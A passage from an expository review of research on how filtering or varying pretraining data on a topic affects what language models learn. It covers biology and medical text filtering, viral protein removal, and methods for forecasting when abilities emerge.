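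Outsiders often can't check any of this, because developers disclose little about their corpora. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

Merullo and colleagues tried to estimate how often terms appeared in the training data from the models themselves. They trained a statistical model to predict these frequencies from how linearly OLMo represented each relation, then applied it to GPT-J, which had learned from a different corpus. Its estimates of how often an object's name appeared were within a factor of ten of the truth 65 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for always guessing the average. It was less useful for co-occurrences, which they use to express their thresholds.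 It also made some very large errors, such as predicting about 975,000 occurrences for the constellation Boötes when there were 2,817. The method requires a model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on models available only through an online service.

### Pretraining with one topic removed

The most relevant experiments remove a topic from the corpus and leave the rest of the training unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues did this with biology text related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the full corpus and on filtered versions. Every model processed 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of their data to make up the difference. The stricter filter discarded every document with at least two words from a list, which removed about 8 per cent of the documents, many of them probably harmless.

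The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the topic when they had to judge each candidate answer separately, but their scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the models could use it, so filtering had left them without the stored facts but still able to work with them.

This is good evidence that an ability can depend on a small part of a corpus, with size and tokens held equal. It can't show whether there is a threshold, or where, because pretraining used either all of the text on the topic or almost none. The results also depend on the test. On the original multiple-choice version, a model could get 46 per cent right by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

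Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, came closer to varying the amount of training data on one subject. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model, trained with individual medical tokens removed, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead was equivalent to reducing compute by a factor of only about 30. Document filters leave medical phrases in other documents, so the difference suggests that models learn a good deal from these remnants.

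They then flipped some of the filter's decisions at random, so that more medical tokens got through. The filter's effectiveness fell along a power law, with the first few errors reducing it most. The curve was smooth, with no threshold, but it measured average loss on medical text, which one would expect to change smoothly under the many-thresholds argument. The random flips also removed ordinary text, so the experiment did not vary the amount of medical text alone.

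Rathi and Radford found that filtering did more damage in larger models, but they increased the amount of text along with the number of parameters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, separated the two by giving every model 150,000 training steps and about 315 billion tokens. They trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. One test compared each model's ranking of the effects of mutations with the ranking in laboratory data, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match.

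From the smallest model to the largest, this correlation rose by 0.196 on viral proteins for models trained on everything and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both groups. Removing the viral data caused a statistically significant loss only at 650 million parameters and above, so someone who tested only small models could have concluded that the data didn't matter. On a separate test of predicting hidden parts of sequences, a single family of viruses accounted for about 77 per cent of the largest model's decline.

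These results imply that larger models learn more from the same text. A topic too rare to affect one model could affect a larger one trained on the same corpus, which agrees with the lower thresholds that Merullo and colleagues found in their larger models. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that sufficiently capable models will learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that slip past a filter, although filtering became more effective as model size increased in their tests. If they are right, a developer who studied only the size of the corpus would miss that the model's greater capability was the cause.

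### Measurements that could give advance warning

Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting when an ability will appear from how often it would help predict the training text. Suppose one document in 50 million exercises the ability and, in experiments, smaller models need about 1,000 such documents to learn it. The threshold would then be a corpus of 50 billion documents, 2.5 times as large as a current corpus of 20 billion. But if a larger model needs only 250 such documents, the threshold falls to 12.5 billion, which the current corpus already exceeds. The forecast therefore needs thresholds from at least two model sizes, to show how fast the requirement falls as models grow.

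The frequency is harder to estimate than the arithmetic implies. Counting mentions of an ability's name can mislead, as the case of "active voice" shows, so the count should cover passages in which the ability would improve a prediction. A developer could check the method on abilities that existing models have, by using the counts to predict the order in which those abilities appeared and comparing it with the real order.

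Developers can also imitate a larger corpus for one topic at a time by training moderate-sized models on corpora in which the topic is two, four and eight times as common as usual, with other text removed to keep the total size the same. If an ability appeared at four times the usual amount, a corpus four times as large might produce it too, provided that the threshold depends on the number of examples, as was nearly the case for simple backdoors, and not on their share of the corpus. The added text would have to be new, since repeated copies may not teach rare skills. Developers would also need to train models with several random seeds at each level.

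Averages can hide jumps, so developers should plot loss or accuracy separately for narrow groups of examples. They should choose the groups in advance, because with 1,000 curves and one run per corpus size, some would seem to jump by chance.

Internal measures may change before behaviour does. At one checkpoint, Merullo and colleagues successfully edited the relation between foods and their countries 65 per cent of the time, although the model's accuracy was only 42 per cent. Later training closed such gaps. But the star relation shows that a model can be accurate without a linear map, so a low internal score doesn't prove that an ability is absent. Testing the pretrained model before reinforcement learning, both with worked examples in the prompt and after brief fine-tuning, would give a better indication of what the corpus alone has taught it.
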